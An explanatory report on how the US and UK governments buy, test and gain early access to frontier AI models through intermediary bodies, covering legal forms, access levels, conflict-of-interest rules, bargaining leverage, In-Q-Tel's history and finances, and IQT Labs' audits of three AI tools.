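# How governments buy, test and gain access to frontier AI through intermediary bodies

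## What an arm's-length public body is and why governments use one for AI

An arm's-length public body is a publicly funded organisation that acts for a government but has some independence from the ministers or departments it serves. In Britain such bodies fund the arts, inspect workplaces and forecast the weather. The American and British governments now also use them to deal with the companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available.

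A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, own the strongest of these models, and a government that wants to use or examine one generally has to ask the owner for access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, held a meeting on the subject in May 2026. Its account, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, describes current approaches to outside access as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. A government with foreign suppliers also has to worry about losing access. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies", according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026).

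Ordinary procurement is also slow, according to the officials in charge of it. Eric Ueland of the White House budget office told a conference in November 2026 that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, had not been comprehensively revised since 1984. He also counted 229 separate purchasing systems outside defence, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). A Pentagon memo of September 2026 calls on the department to buy "faster, simpler, and more competitively", according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026). Draft rules from the same month would have officials use simplified procedures for commercial purchases of up to $9 million, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *RFO Round Two* (2026). If the reforms work, one reason for going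 round the ordinary rules will weaken. The complaints about slowness come from reformers, however, and do not measure how long it takes to buy an AI model.

Departments may also be poorly placed to judge an AI system. A benefits department knows its caseload but may know little about how a language model fails, and officials who have promised a minister a working system have some reason not to look hard for faults. The vendor knows the model better but has an interest in selling it. Governments set up national testing institutes partly to fill this gap. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes their aim as building technical capacity inside government and notes that they have access to specific national security information.

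### Buying, testing and early access

A government may want to buy a model, test it or get early access to it, and people often confuse these three tasks. Buying a model gives the government a right to use it on agreed terms. Testing a model produces a finding about what it can do or how it behaves, and the tester doesn't have to use it for anything else. Early access gives the government a model before its wider release. Testers can use the extra time, as can the people who defend networks if the model is good at finding weaknesses that attackers might exploit.

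A government can succeed at buying, testing or gaining access to AI without being able to do the other two. A department that buys a licence usually gets the finished product through much the same interface as other customers, with no right to examine the underlying model. A testing agreement gives no right to deploy the model. A ministry that obtains a model a month early cannot use that time if it employs nobody who can examine the model.

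Buying, testing and gaining early access also involve different incentives. A buyer wants a low price and few restrictions, while a tester wants deep access and the freedom to publish bad news. Officials who depend on a developer's goodwill for early access would rather not annoy it. A body that does all three might soften a finding to keep its early access, or play down a flaw in a model it has already decided to buy.

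RUSI's commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* divides the subject by who gets access: governments, which claim a right to see and assess a model; independent evaluators, who test it to provide assurance; and cybersecurity researchers and companies, who use it for defence. This is useful for classifying those who want access, but it doesn't separate the tasks of buying, testing and seeking early access, because one government may be doing all three at once through offices that have little contact with each other.

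### Legal forms and distance from ministers

British officials use "arm's-length body" in a narrow sense. The government's guidance page *Public bodies* lists three types. An executive agency, such as the Met Office, is a distinct unit that legally remains part of its department. A non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency, works outside any department but within a strategic framework that ministers set. A non-ministerial department, such as the Food Standards Agency, is a department without its own minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies*, a 2016 handbook that the page still links to, a body's category should depend on how much freedom from ministerial control it needs to do its job.

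The bodies that deal with AI companies mostly take other forms.

- A separate not-for-profit corporation has its own board and can sign contracts and hold shares in its own name. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies on behalf of US intelligence agencies, is the best-known example.
- A public investment fund puts state money into companies, usually through managers who choose the investments. The fund may itself be a company that the state owns.
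- A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a privately run US body that works for a government sponsor under restrictions on outside work.
- An office inside a ministry has no separate legal existence, and such independence as it has rests on custom. The UK AI Security Institute is one.

Governments probably choose an office of this last kind for testing partly for administrative reasons, although it looks like the weakest arrangement on paper and independence matters a good deal in testing. Under the Cabinet Office handbook, departments should create new public bodies only as a last resort, when there is a pressing need and no viable alternative. The handbook also describes "offices and taskforces", which are distinct groups within a department, usually with a specific task or project, and fall outside the formal classification. A minister can set one up quickly, without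 creating a new legal entity.

Four questions give a rough measure of how far any of these bodies stands from government.

Arm's-length bodies differ in whether they have their own legal personality, which allows a body to make contracts, own property and sue in its own name. A non-departmental public body usually has it, but an executive agency does not, so any promise the agency makes is legally its department's.

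An executive agency's funding is part of its department's budget request to Parliament. A non-departmental public body usually relies on a grant from its department, but may also raise levies or accept charitable donations. Other income can make a body less dependent on ministers but more dependent on whoever provides that income. The government's guidance *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)* says that every type of arm's-length body is still accountable to Parliament for what it spends.

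Arm's-length bodies differ in who appoints their heads. A minister appoints the chief executive of an executive agency. For a non-departmental public body, ministers normally appoint the chair and the other non-executive members, and have only a right to be consulted about the chief executive. The power to dismiss matters at least as much as the power to appoint, because a head whom a minister can remove at will has reason to anticipate what the minister wants.

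The Cabinet Office's list of characteristics for arm's-length bodies covers funding, appointments, staffing and accounts, but not who decides which findings a body publishes. That omission hardly matters for a weather service, but for a body that tests AI models, control over publication may matter more than any of the four listed characteristics. The decision does not always rest with the minister or the body, because a developer can make confidentiality a condition of access.

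A corporation with its own board whose only customer is the government is legally independent but has very little financial independence. Legal form therefore does not settle whether government controls an organisation. According to the handbook, British statisticians decide this by looking at appointments, vetoes over appointments, funding that comes with control over how the body spends it, and any general right to run the body from day to day.

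### Contracts, memoranda and shares

A government or its intermediary can use several instruments to deal with an AI company, and its choice largely determines what it can later require of the company.

An ordinary contract exchanges money for goods or services under the government's standard purchasing rules. It binds both sides and includes the rules' standard clauses on matters such as termination and data rights. An other transaction agreement is a US contract form, outside most ordinary procurement rules, that agencies use for research and prototypes. It is also binding, but the parties write far more of the terms themselves. This suits a company that has never sold to government and dislikes the paperwork, but the agreement may lack a protection that the agency forgets to negotiate. Proposed rules from September 2026 would clarify when agencies may use this authority alongside standard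 research solicitations, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026).

A non-binding memorandum records what two parties intend to do, but neither can sue if the other stops doing it. Lawyers can agree on one quickly, and it suits testing arrangements in which no money changes hands. However, a developer can withdraw and face only some embarrassment.

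Equity means shares in the company. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If a fund holds a warrant to buy at $2 and the shares reach $5, it can make $3 on each. Either may let a government profit if the company succeeds, and a large enough stake may bring information or a vote. To get a right to use or test the company's model, the government also needs one of the other instruments.

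### Levels of access to a model

"Access" can mean anything from an account on a public website to a copy of the model itself. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), adopts a three-level scale from earlier research. The report draws on three workshops and on consultations, which involved 39 experts in total. In the table, "weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model, and "activations" are the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer.

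| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (AL1) | Answers to prompts, patterns of refusal, basic documentation | That a particular weakness or ability exists; a failure to find one is weak evidence that it does not |
| Grey-box (AL2) | Some internal data such as word-by-word probabilities, the model's raw written reasoning, the ability to train it further, fuller documentation | How far a determined user could push the model, with more confidence |
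| White-box (AL3) | Weights, activations, training data, design and security documents | Probably the most accurate estimate of risk, with some view of why the model behaves as it does |

Black-box testing is weak partly because a tester can try only a limited number of prompts, and those prompts reflect what the tester thought to ask. Hurel and colleagues also cite an argument by Stephen Casper and others that black-box explanations can misidentify which part of the input caused the output, because the tester doesn't know the model's design.

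As safeguards, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. If a model refuses to help a tester with a pathogen, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the model knows. The tester needs a version with the safeguards reduced or removed to measure the model's underlying ability, and the version the public will get to measure the safeguards. A developer can supply a model with reduced safeguards through an ordinary query interface, so a tester may have one without seeing any of the model's internals, and access to some internals does not guarantee it. According to Hurel and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving external evaluators both internal access and unmitigated versions "where appropriate", but does not define "appropriate".

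The timing of a test also affects what testers can conclude. Before release, testers typically examine development checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model that the developer may still be changing. Their findings apply to the snapshot but may not apply to the released product.

Developers have reason to limit evaluators' access to their models, because each deeper level of access exposes more to theft. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, ranging from theft of the model to an evaluator's login that still works after the job is over. Google, itself a developer, supported their project, but the security concerns are plausible regardless. Their framework covers private evaluators but not government regulators. A state body may be able to offer secure buildings and vetted staff, which would weaken the objection to deeper access. The developer would still have to agree to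 grant that access or be legally required to do so.

### Personal and organisational conflicts of interest

A tester with deep access can still give a biased answer. The US purchasing rules treat two sources of bias separately.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor's employee who does certain purchasing work has a personal conflict of interest if a financial interest, personal activity or relationship could impair their ability to act impartially in the government's interest. A clear example is someone who helps an agency choose between AI vendors and whose spouse owns shares in one of them. According to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025), the contractor must collect disclosures of interests from employees who do this work and keep anyone with a conflict off the task.

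A body has an organisational conflict of interest when its other work or income could bias its advice or testing, or give it an unfair advantage. The conflict exists even if every employee is scrupulous. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5*, in the version in force from March 2026, is based on two principles: preventing conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgement, and preventing unfair competitive advantage. It also applies to non-profit organisations, including those "created largely or wholly with Government funds".

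Several of its provisions fit AI work closely, although their drafters were thinking of submarines and lasers. An agency may not hire a contractor to evaluate the contractor's own offers or a competitor's without safeguards for objectivity. A contractor that helps a regulator process licence applications should not advise the applicants at the same time, or for a reasonable period afterwards. A contractor that can use "the leverage of the contract" to obtain other companies' secrets must agree to protect them and to use them only for the purpose the companies supplied them for. A body that examines several developers' unreleased models would hold secrets of this kind.

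The rules leave gaps for bodies that test AI. The evaluation clause covers only offers to sell. If a body holds shares in a developer and tests that developer's model outside any purchase, at most the general principle about bias applies, and an official has to judge the particular facts. An agency head can also waive the rules in writing. The rules apply only to contracts, so they don't cover a ministry's own testing office or a non-binding memorandum, and an agency that uses an other transaction agreement would generally have to write its own conflict terms into it.

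The text on organisational conflicts of interest may soon change. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) would move it to a new subpart and sort the conflicts into three types: unequal access to information, impaired objectivity, and biased ground rules, where a contractor helps write the specification for a competition it then enters. The government left that proposal for separate rulemaking. The interim text that nearly all agencies now use, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the older provisions almost word for word. In September 2026 the government proposed a permanent rewrite of the part that contains them and took comments until 19 October (Wiley, *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, 2026).

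### Leverage

In bargaining, leverage is one side's ability to change the other's terms. It depends on what each side would lose without a deal and what penalties each can impose.

In a hypothetical case, a ministry wants to buy a model, but the vendor's usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with the model) forbids something the ministry wants to do. Accepting the ban would cost the ministry £5 million a year, while switching to a slightly worse rival model would cost it £4 million a year, so it can credibly threaten to leave. The vendor would lose £20 million a year in profit without the deal, and lifting the ban would cost it £10 million in other customers' goodwill, so it should give way.

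Without the rival model, failing to reach a deal would cost the ministry £60 million. The vendor still has £20 million at stake and would still rather lift the ban than lose the sale. But the ministry has lost its leverage, because the vendor knows that the ministry would accept the ban rather than go without the model.

The same calculation applies to penalties. If the rival is available again and lifting the ban would cost the vendor £25 million, the vendor would rather lose the £20 million contract. But if the government can also shut it out of other public work worth £30 million, refusing would cost it £50 million, and it has reason to yield. The threat is only as strong as the government's willingness to carry it out, and the government will be less willing if other departments rely on the same model. Vendors can also penalise the government, for example by withholding early access to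 the next model.

Figures for real disputes are much harder to find, and some of the losses are not financial. A company may keep a rule because its staff would resign if it were dropped, or because its founders believe in it. But the sums suggest that a testing body that buys nothing and regulates nobody is likely to be weak, because it has no contract to withhold and no penalty to impose. It has to offer the developer something useful, such as expertise or a credible outside opinion, or rely on the leverage of another part of government.

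## In-Q-Tel, the not-for-profit investor for US intelligence agencies

In-Q-Tel is a private not-for-profit corporation that invests public money in young technology companies whose products American intelligence agencies might want. The CIA set it up in 1999 and still has a contract with it, but In-Q-Tel has its own board of trustees and is not part of any government department. German reported in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (2025) that it has helped to launch more than 800 companies. American reformers often propose copying it.

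### Why the CIA wanted an outside investor

During the Cold War the CIA sponsored some of the most advanced technology in the world, including the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites. By the 1990s commercial companies had overtaken it in information technology. According to Yannuzzi (2000), a member of the CIA team that started In-Q-Tel, the agency's leaders concluded that they could not match the market for speed or talent. Many people in Silicon Valley knew little about what the agency needed. Small companies also tended to avoid government contracts because complying with the Federal Acquisition Regulation cost too much.

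The CIA's formal manner was also an obstacle to reaching young engineers. George Tenet, its director at the time, later wrote, "To them, we were their fathers: stiff, buttoned up, wearing suits."

CIA staff spent four months in 1998 trying out the idea on venture capitalists, company executives and members of Congress. *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003) reports that the staff rejected several purely governmental models, mainly because they doubted that a government organisation could react quickly enough. They then asked Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin, to found a corporation, which he did in February 1999. Its board hired Gilman Louie, a video-game developer, to run it.

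### How a need becomes an investment

A charter agreement, originally for five years, sets the general terms of the CIA's relationship with In-Q-Tel, and a separate contract, renewed annually, provides the funding and describes the work. The CIA can therefore cut off funding within about a year, but it does not approve individual deals. Yannuzzi explains that the agency meant to judge In-Q-Tel on the solutions it produced and let it make the decisions along the way.

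Accounts differ on the legal basis of the contract. Yannuzzi describes an agreement outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, modelled on the "other transaction" agreements that Congress had let the Defense Department use. Molzahn, who interviewed the CIA's contracting officer, writes that the contracts follow the Regulation but that the agency used a 1949 statute to waive parts of it. Both may be describing the same hybrid arrangement, since Molzahn adds that the CIA thought a true "other transaction" would allow more flexibility. In practice, In-Q-Tel can sign deals with companies without passing on most of the government's standard clauses.

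An office inside the CIA, the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, connects the two organisations. Its duties also included protecting the agency's security and counterintelligence interests, according to an archived page from the CIA. In 2003 Molzahn described a formal process of eight steps, which comes down to this:

1. The CIA sets its strategic goals, and the interface office asks users across the agency what problems they have.
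2. The office ranks the problems, strips out classified detail and passes the resulting "problem set" to In-Q-Tel.
3. In-Q-Tel's staff look for companies that might already be working on something suitable, and examine the technology closely.
4. In-Q-Tel negotiates a deal with the company it prefers.
5. The company adapts its product, In-Q-Tel tests a prototype, and people inside the agency try it out.
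6. If the trial succeeds, the agency buys the product under a separate contract.

In-Q-Tel actively scouts for companies. It looks into about 1,000 a year, and junior staff read trade publications and phone firms that have never applied. Its vetting can be severe. German recounts that one chief executive told an Air Force researcher in 2004 that a group of PhDs had spent two or three months in his office, asking questions that no commercial customer had asked. In-Q-Tel also writes up what it learns about companies it doesn't fund, so an agency may benefit even without a deal.

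Getting the CIA to adopt tested products has been the hardest step. In 2001, Business Executives for National Security, a non-profit group, led an independent review for Congress. The review found few faults in how In-Q-Tel chose and funded companies, but a tested product might still need approval from up to six CIA review boards before anyone could install it. Many potential users inside the agency did not know what In-Q-Tel could do. The CIA responded with a central fund for trials, which normally lasted 12 to 18 months, so that departments would not have to pay for them from their own budgets.

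By February 2014 In-Q-Tel had invested in 225 companies, and agencies had tried products from more than 70% of them, according to *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* by Smith (2014), who was In-Q-Tel's outside lawyer. The figure is encouraging, but an agency may try a product and never use it again, so the share of companies whose products agencies went on to adopt would be a better measure.

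### What a typical deal contains

In-Q-Tel, now also called IQT, offers companies two kinds of deal. A technology development agreement is usually worth between $500,000 and $3 million and pays for work on the product and a licence to use it. An equity-only investment is usually between $250,000 and $500,000. Both give In-Q-Tel a small shareholding and the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, according to IQT's *our history*.

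In slides for the US Department of Energy, In-Q-Tel (2024) described itself as a non-controlling investor that invests alongside venture capital firms. It listed loans and warrants among its instruments, along with information rights, which normally let an investor see a company's accounts and plans. The warrants let In-Q-Tel profit from a company's growth without paying for a larger stake at the start.

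Only about 15% to 20% of the money in a development agreement buys shares, according to Reinert (2013), in *In-Q-Tel*, a critical study in a Northwestern University law journal. The rest pays for licences and for engineers to adapt the product to an agency's needs. In a $2 million deal, perhaps $300,000 to $400,000 would buy shares. The shares have a use beyond profit because, as an In-Q-Tel director remarked in 2004, a mere customer is often the last to know when a company is in trouble.

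Companies keep the rights to what they invent, or share them with In-Q-Tel on ordinary commercial terms. The original charter gave the federal government a permanent, paid-up licence to use the inventions for its own purposes. Yannuzzi thought technology companies would deal with In-Q-Tel only if its intellectual property terms were standard for the industry.

The best-known example is Keyhole, a small mapping company that wanted to build a tool for the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency. In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole in 2003, when it typically put between $500,000 and $2.5 million into a company. In-Q-Tel says that within weeks the agency was using the software to support American troops in Iraq. Google then bought Keyhole and, two years after In-Q-Tel's investment, released a commercial version of the software as Google Earth.

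Keyhole shows why the CIA preferred this approach to commissioning its own software. Many commercial customers would pay to maintain and improve the product, and the intelligence agencies would be only one group of customers. Keyhole also shows how little control the agencies get from this arrangement. A small investor cannot normally stop the sale of a company, and the new owner decides what to build next.

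In-Q-Tel often points to the private money that follows its own. In 2014 it reported $11 of venture capital for each dollar it invested, and by 2025 it reported about $40. Some investors value its technical vetting. A director of General Catalyst, a large venture firm, told German that it was worth having as a "stamp of approval". But the ratio does not show that In-Q-Tel caused the other investments. It may have picked companies that were already attractive, and larger funding rounds across the industry may explain part of the rise.

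### Public funding and assets

Because In-Q-Tel is a tax-exempt charity, it has to file public annual accounts. The table uses ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* for the years up to 2024 and Civic Intelligence's *In Q Tel Inc* for 2025.

| Year to March | Contributions and grants ($ million) | Total assets ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 56.5 | 178.0 |
| 2015 | 93.9 | 418.7 |
| 2020 | 103.2 | 625.2 |
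| 2021 | 115.9 | 928.1 |
| 2023 | 124.3 | 1,028.0 |
| 2024 | 103.3 | 997.5 |
| 2025 | 114.2 | 980.6 |

In the year to March 2025, In-Q-Tel had total revenue of $132.1 million, of which $114.2 million (about 86%) came from government grants. It received no other contributions. It spent $134.1 million, a little over half of it on pay and benefits for about 200 staff. At the end of the year it held $506.0 million in mission-related investments and $362.1 million in publicly traded securities.

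The CIA originally hoped that In-Q-Tel would become self-sustaining over time and rely less on public money. That has not happened. Between March 2011 and March 2025, In-Q-Tel took in about $1.4 billion in contributions, while its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) rose by about $780 million. It may have good reasons to hold large reserves, since start-ups take years to pay off and Congress could cut the annual grant. Still, with nearly $1 billion in assets, it could probably pay for several years of deals on its own.

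According to Molzahn, an early agreement split In-Q-Tel's investment profits equally between its work on the CIA's problem sets and technology projects chosen by the agency. By 2014, Smith described the returns simply as being for In-Q-Tel's purposes.

### Conflicts of interest among trustees and executives

A 2016 Wall Street Journal investigation found that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's 11 trustees had financial connections to companies it had funded, according to Szoldra, in *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups are under scrutiny*. The newspaper counted at least 17 investments in which a trustee had some financial interest. In three cases a trustee sat on both In-Q-Tel's board and the company's. The Journal's report included Forterra Systems, a virtual-reality business that needed money and had little commercial appeal. In-Q-Tel invested in it in 2007, partly on the recommendation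 of a man who sat on both boards.

Seventeen investments would be less than 8% of the 225 that In-Q-Tel had made by early 2014, so most of its deals probably had no such connection. But the Journal could count only the connections it found, and In-Q-Tel keeps some investments secret. Forterra later developed tools that the military found useful, and a trustee who knew the business well may have been right to recommend it. Still, an outsider can't tell whether such a recommendation is well informed or self-interested.

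In-Q-Tel told the Journal that it needs people with deep connections in the technology industry to find the best companies, which makes such conflicts hard to avoid. Trustees could recommend a business in which they had an interest if they disclosed the interest to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and took no part in reviewing or voting on the deal. These conditions don't address the influence of the recommendation itself, which may matter more than the vote when staff have 1,000 companies to consider and a trustee asks them to look at one.

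The current rules are similar. Trustees, officers and employees must disclose conflicts and stay out of the decision, according to In-Q-Tel's tax filing, reproduced by Civic Intelligence. A majority of the trustees who have no conflict can waive the rule for a trustee or officer, and the ethics officer can waive it for an ordinary employee. In-Q-Tel also reported a transaction of $593,748 in which a trustee, T. Schlein, had an interest. Such disclosures are required and are not in themselves a sign of wrongdoing. In-Q-Tel stated on the tax form that it does not make its governing documents, conflict policy or financial statements public, so outsiders have little basis for judging how often it grants waivers.

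A second dispute concerned In-Q-Tel's then chief executive, Christopher Darby. In November 2021 Chain Bridge I filed to raise $200 million on the stock market. It was a "blank cheque" company, which sells shares to the public first and then looks for a private business to buy. Its target was a national security technology company that would benefit from defence spending. The Intercept (2022) reported that Darby chaired Chain Bridge, and that an investment group he led with In-Q-Tel's president, Stephen Bowsher, and a third investor owned 16.21% of it. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called it "the revolving door on steroids".

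In-Q-Tel replied that its trustees had assessed and approved the venture in advance as a separate activity of Darby's, set conditions to keep potential conflicts apart from its work, and continued to review it. The Intercept produced no evidence that Darby had steered an In-Q-Tel investment to help Chain Bridge. But the connection to In-Q-Tel was still valuable. AIM13, an investment firm, writes that its relationship with In-Q-Tel's leadership team got it the chance to invest alongside them in the entity that sponsored Chain Bridge. Darby stepped down as chief executive in September 2023, and Bowsher succeeded him.

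In-Q-Tel's ordinary staff may also have a personal interest in the companies it backs. According to Reinert, as of 2005 In-Q-Tel put 20% to 40% of each employee's salary into a compulsory fund, which invested one dollar for every three that In-Q-Tel invested. This gives employees a reason to choose companies that will survive. It may also give them a reason to prefer a profitable company to a more useful one, and to think well of a product in which they have a stake.

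In-Q-Tel also has an organisational conflict of interest, because it advises agencies on which technologies are good while owning stakes in some of the companies that make them.

### The legal case against the model

Reinert accepts that the CIA should work with private companies on research but argues that it should not do so by sponsoring an investment firm. Venture investing is risky, and he thinks the CIA isn't equipped to succeed at it. He also argues that a government buying shares in private companies raises greater ethical concerns, and he warns that investing in firms with operations abroad exposes the United States to avoidable foreign legal disputes.

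The objection about competence seems the weakest of these, because the CIA created In-Q-Tel so that its own officials would not have to pick investments. Louie claimed a cumulative return of 26% by late 2005. That figure is hard to check because In-Q-Tel does not regularly publish its investment performance, but the growth in its assets gives no sign of disastrous investing.

In-Q-Tel's foreign exposure has probably grown since Reinert wrote. It now has offices in London, Munich, Singapore and Sydney, and in its filing for the year to March 2025 it listed $70.7 million of investments and other spending outside the United States. In-Q-Tel answers that useful technology comes from all over the world, and that it has never invested in a Chinese or Russian company. Whether the legal risk outweighs the benefit depends on how often disputes arise, and Reinert argues more from the possibility of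 disputes than from a record of cases.

Reinert's complaint about oversight is harder to answer. The 2001 review panel had only two years of results to examine, and it recommended a full assessment when the first charter ended in July 2004. The CIA extended the charter without one, and Reinert found that no independent body had fully assessed In-Q-Tel in the years up to 2013. Much of the later praise comes from CIA directors, In-Q-Tel itself or companies it funded.

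### Whether the model fits frontier developers

In-Q-Tel's influence depends on dealing with companies while they are small. If a start-up is worth $20 million, a $500,000 investment buys 2.5% of it. The company may also badly need an introduction to a government customer, so it has good reason to accept an observer and adapt its product.

A frontier developer is a very different sort of company. Suppose one raises $10 billion from investors in a round that values it at $200 billion. This is an assumption, but not an extravagant one for a leading technology company: investors valued Palantir, a data-analysis company that In-Q-Tel backed early on, at $250 billion in 2025. In-Q-Tel's entire public funding for the year to March 2025 would supply about 1.1% of the round. The share of the company it could buy is

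$114.2 million ÷ $200 billion ≈ 0.057%.

In-Q-Tel's entire public grant for 2025 would buy about 0.057% of an AI company valued at $200 billion, leaving nothing from the grant for staff or other deals. If In-Q-Tel sold everything it owned, it could buy about 0.49%. A 5% stake would cost $10 billion, or roughly 88 years of public funding at the 2025 rate.

A holding of 0.057% would give In-Q-Tel almost no influence. In-Q-Tel could not block a decision or elect a director, and a company of that size would have little reason to offer it an observer's seat. The shares would also carry no right to use or test a model. If In-Q-Tel threatened to withdraw, the developer could easily replace the money.

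In-Q-Tel's other attractions are also weaker for frontier developers. Its chief of staff, Yan Zheng, calls it a "translation layer" between government and small innovators, who might otherwise never get through government procurement. A frontier developer can hire its own government sales team, and agencies already know it. The government's licence to inventions would not help much either, because it covers what a company invents under the agreement and so presumably would not cover a model that the developer had already built with its own money.

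The CIA designed In-Q-Tel to be easy for companies to deal with and told it to use standard commercial terms, so pressing a vendor to change its usage policy would also fit poorly with its purpose. In-Q-Tel has no leverage of its own over such policies, though the agencies behind it may have some as customers.

Investing earlier would lower the price. In-Q-Tel backed Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, when it was young, and by 2025 investors valued the company at $14 billion. A fund that bought into a future AI developer in its first year might own a noticeable share for very little money. But it would have to pick the right company, and later funding rounds would shrink its share unless it kept buying.

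In-Q-Tel is better suited to smaller companies that build products on frontier models, for example by adapting one to search intelligence reports. A $3 million work programme could make a real difference to a company of that size. But a start-up that rents its model from a frontier developer cannot give an agency permissions that it doesn't have itself, so the developer's usage policy would still apply. In-Q-Tel can also help agencies judge AI products without investing in their makers, and its research arm, IQT Labs, has audited three AI tools.

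### The October 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

In-Q-Tel long ago expanded beyond its first customer and now works with more than a dozen US government bodies, as well as the British and Australian intelligence communities. At the start of October 2026, the Pentagon's critical technologies office announced a partnership with In-Q-Tel and the CIA (Newsroom America, *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters*, 2026).

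The agreement gives the Pentagon's research and engineering staff access to In-Q-Tel's scouting and to its portfolio of early-stage companies. In-Q-Tel will look for products and examine the technology in six areas, including applied artificial intelligence, biomanufacturing, hypersonic weapons and quantum technology. The Pentagon is to find a military sponsor and a route into service for each product that passes. Michael Dodd, the official in charge, set a goal of getting working commercial prototypes out of the laboratory and into field evaluations with military commands in the first 12 months.

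This division of labour addresses the weakness that the 2001 review found, because it makes someone inside the department responsible for finding a user. But the Pentagon could meet the target without buying anything, since a field evaluation is only a trial. The announcement named no budget and did not explain how In-Q-Tel would handle an examination of a company in which it owns shares, or of that company's rival.

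The agreement will probably matter only indirectly for frontier AI. It concerns early-stage companies and firms that don't usually sell to the military, so it may bring the Pentagon more applications built on frontier models. It gives the Pentagon no new claim on the developers of those models.

### Copies and proposed copies

Other parts of the American government began to imitate In-Q-Tel within a few years. The Army started a fund called OnPoint Technologies in 2002, and NASA later chartered Red Planet Capital, according to Grey Dynamics' *In-Q-Tel*. An Army advisory panel had concluded in 2001 that existing programmes were flexible enough, but Congress set aside $25 million for an Army fund anyway. Carlson reported in *Govt Agencies Aim Capital at Private Sector* (2006) that several agencies were pursuing similar ventures with much less publicity than the CIA, and that critics were calling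 the trend risky.

*Creating a US Innovation Accelerator Modeled On In-Q-Tel* (Alvarez, Ling and Stebbins, 2025) proposes a more ambitious civilian version, an independent non-profit or public benefit corporation that would invest in companies working on national needs, perhaps starting with biotechnology and health care. It would help companies whose work is too advanced for a research grant but too risky for private investors. In return, a company might have to keep its operations and manufacturing in the United States for a period such as ten years.

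The accelerator would differ from In-Q-Tel in its funding. Congress could provide the initial funding, but Alvarez and colleagues also suggest voluntary investments from federal employees' retirement savings, state pension funds, existing small-business research grants, or a national wealth fund. They want the accelerator to repay its funders within ten years and then support itself, which In-Q-Tel has not done in more than 25 years. They also want it to account for its investments publicly, continuously and in full. That would be a clear improvement on In-Q-Tel, and it would be easier for a body with no secret customers.

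The proposal leaves out much of what makes In-Q-Tel work. In-Q-Tel starts with a list of problems from agencies that may buy the solutions, and an office inside the CIA is responsible for bringing the products into the agency. The proposed accelerator would serve "national needs" and consult many agencies, but it might have no committed buyer. It is also supposed to earn exceptional returns from companies that private investors have turned down, which is a lot to ask of any fund, especially one that holds pension savings.

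The case for a civilian version of In-Q-Tel is weakest in AI. The main argument for the accelerator is a shortage of private capital, but Alvarez and colleagues themselves point out that start-ups applying AI to health care can readily find private money, while companies developing new antibiotics struggle to. The argument gives little reason to invest in a frontier developer that can already raise billions. A public fund might still want AI shares for national influence or a financial return, and British public funds now take stakes in AI companies.

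## In-Q-Tel's own audits of three AI tools

Between June 2021 and January 2023, IQT Labs, the technical arm of In-Q-Tel, audited three AI tools and published the results. FakeFinder tries to detect deepfakes, which are videos manipulated with AI. RoBERTa is a language model that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2019. SkyScan photographs passing aircraft and labels the pictures. The audits are an early public record of an arm's-length body examining AI with intelligence agencies in mind, but they are dated. IQT Labs set up the programme about 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, and none of the three tools comes close to a current frontier model.

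IQT Labs could publish its audits because it avoided classified material. *A Practitioner's Perspective* (Chadda, 2023) describes the subjects of the audits as unclassified "proxy problems" that stand in for the ones agencies actually face.

### Turning an ethics guide into tests

The auditors took their questions from the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, a guide for intelligence staff who buy, build or use AI. One question is whether anyone has tested the system for security threats at every level, from the ordinary software up to the model. Although the guide says it "is not a checklist", IQT Labs used parts of it somewhat like one. Andrea Brennen and Ryan Ashley, who ran the first audit, had three months and could not answer every question. They explain in *AI Assurance*, a series of posts about that audit, that they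 chose the parts of the guide on goals and risks, human accountability, bias, and testing. They then examined the tool from four angles: ethics, user experience, bias and cybersecurity.

The guide lists questions but doesn't set criteria for passing. Brennen points out in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that its section on bias, for instance, doesn't specify how to test a model for bias or when an auditor should worry about the result. The auditors had to find methods elsewhere. For bias, they borrowed a threshold from American discrimination law, and for security, they attacked the system. For user experience, they took the perspective of a first-time user and compared what the tool claimed to do with what it could have learned from its training data.

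For ethics, they filled in an ethical matrix, a grid with a row for each group of people the tool might affect and columns for autonomy, well-being and justice. Brennen and Ashley started with six groups, including the people who appear in the videos. They then showed the grid to a lawyer, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, none of whom had any connection with the tool, and added two groups they had missed, media consumers and video producers. The exercise doesn't measure anything, but it made a designer and a software engineer, neither with formal training in ethics, write down who the tool might harm.

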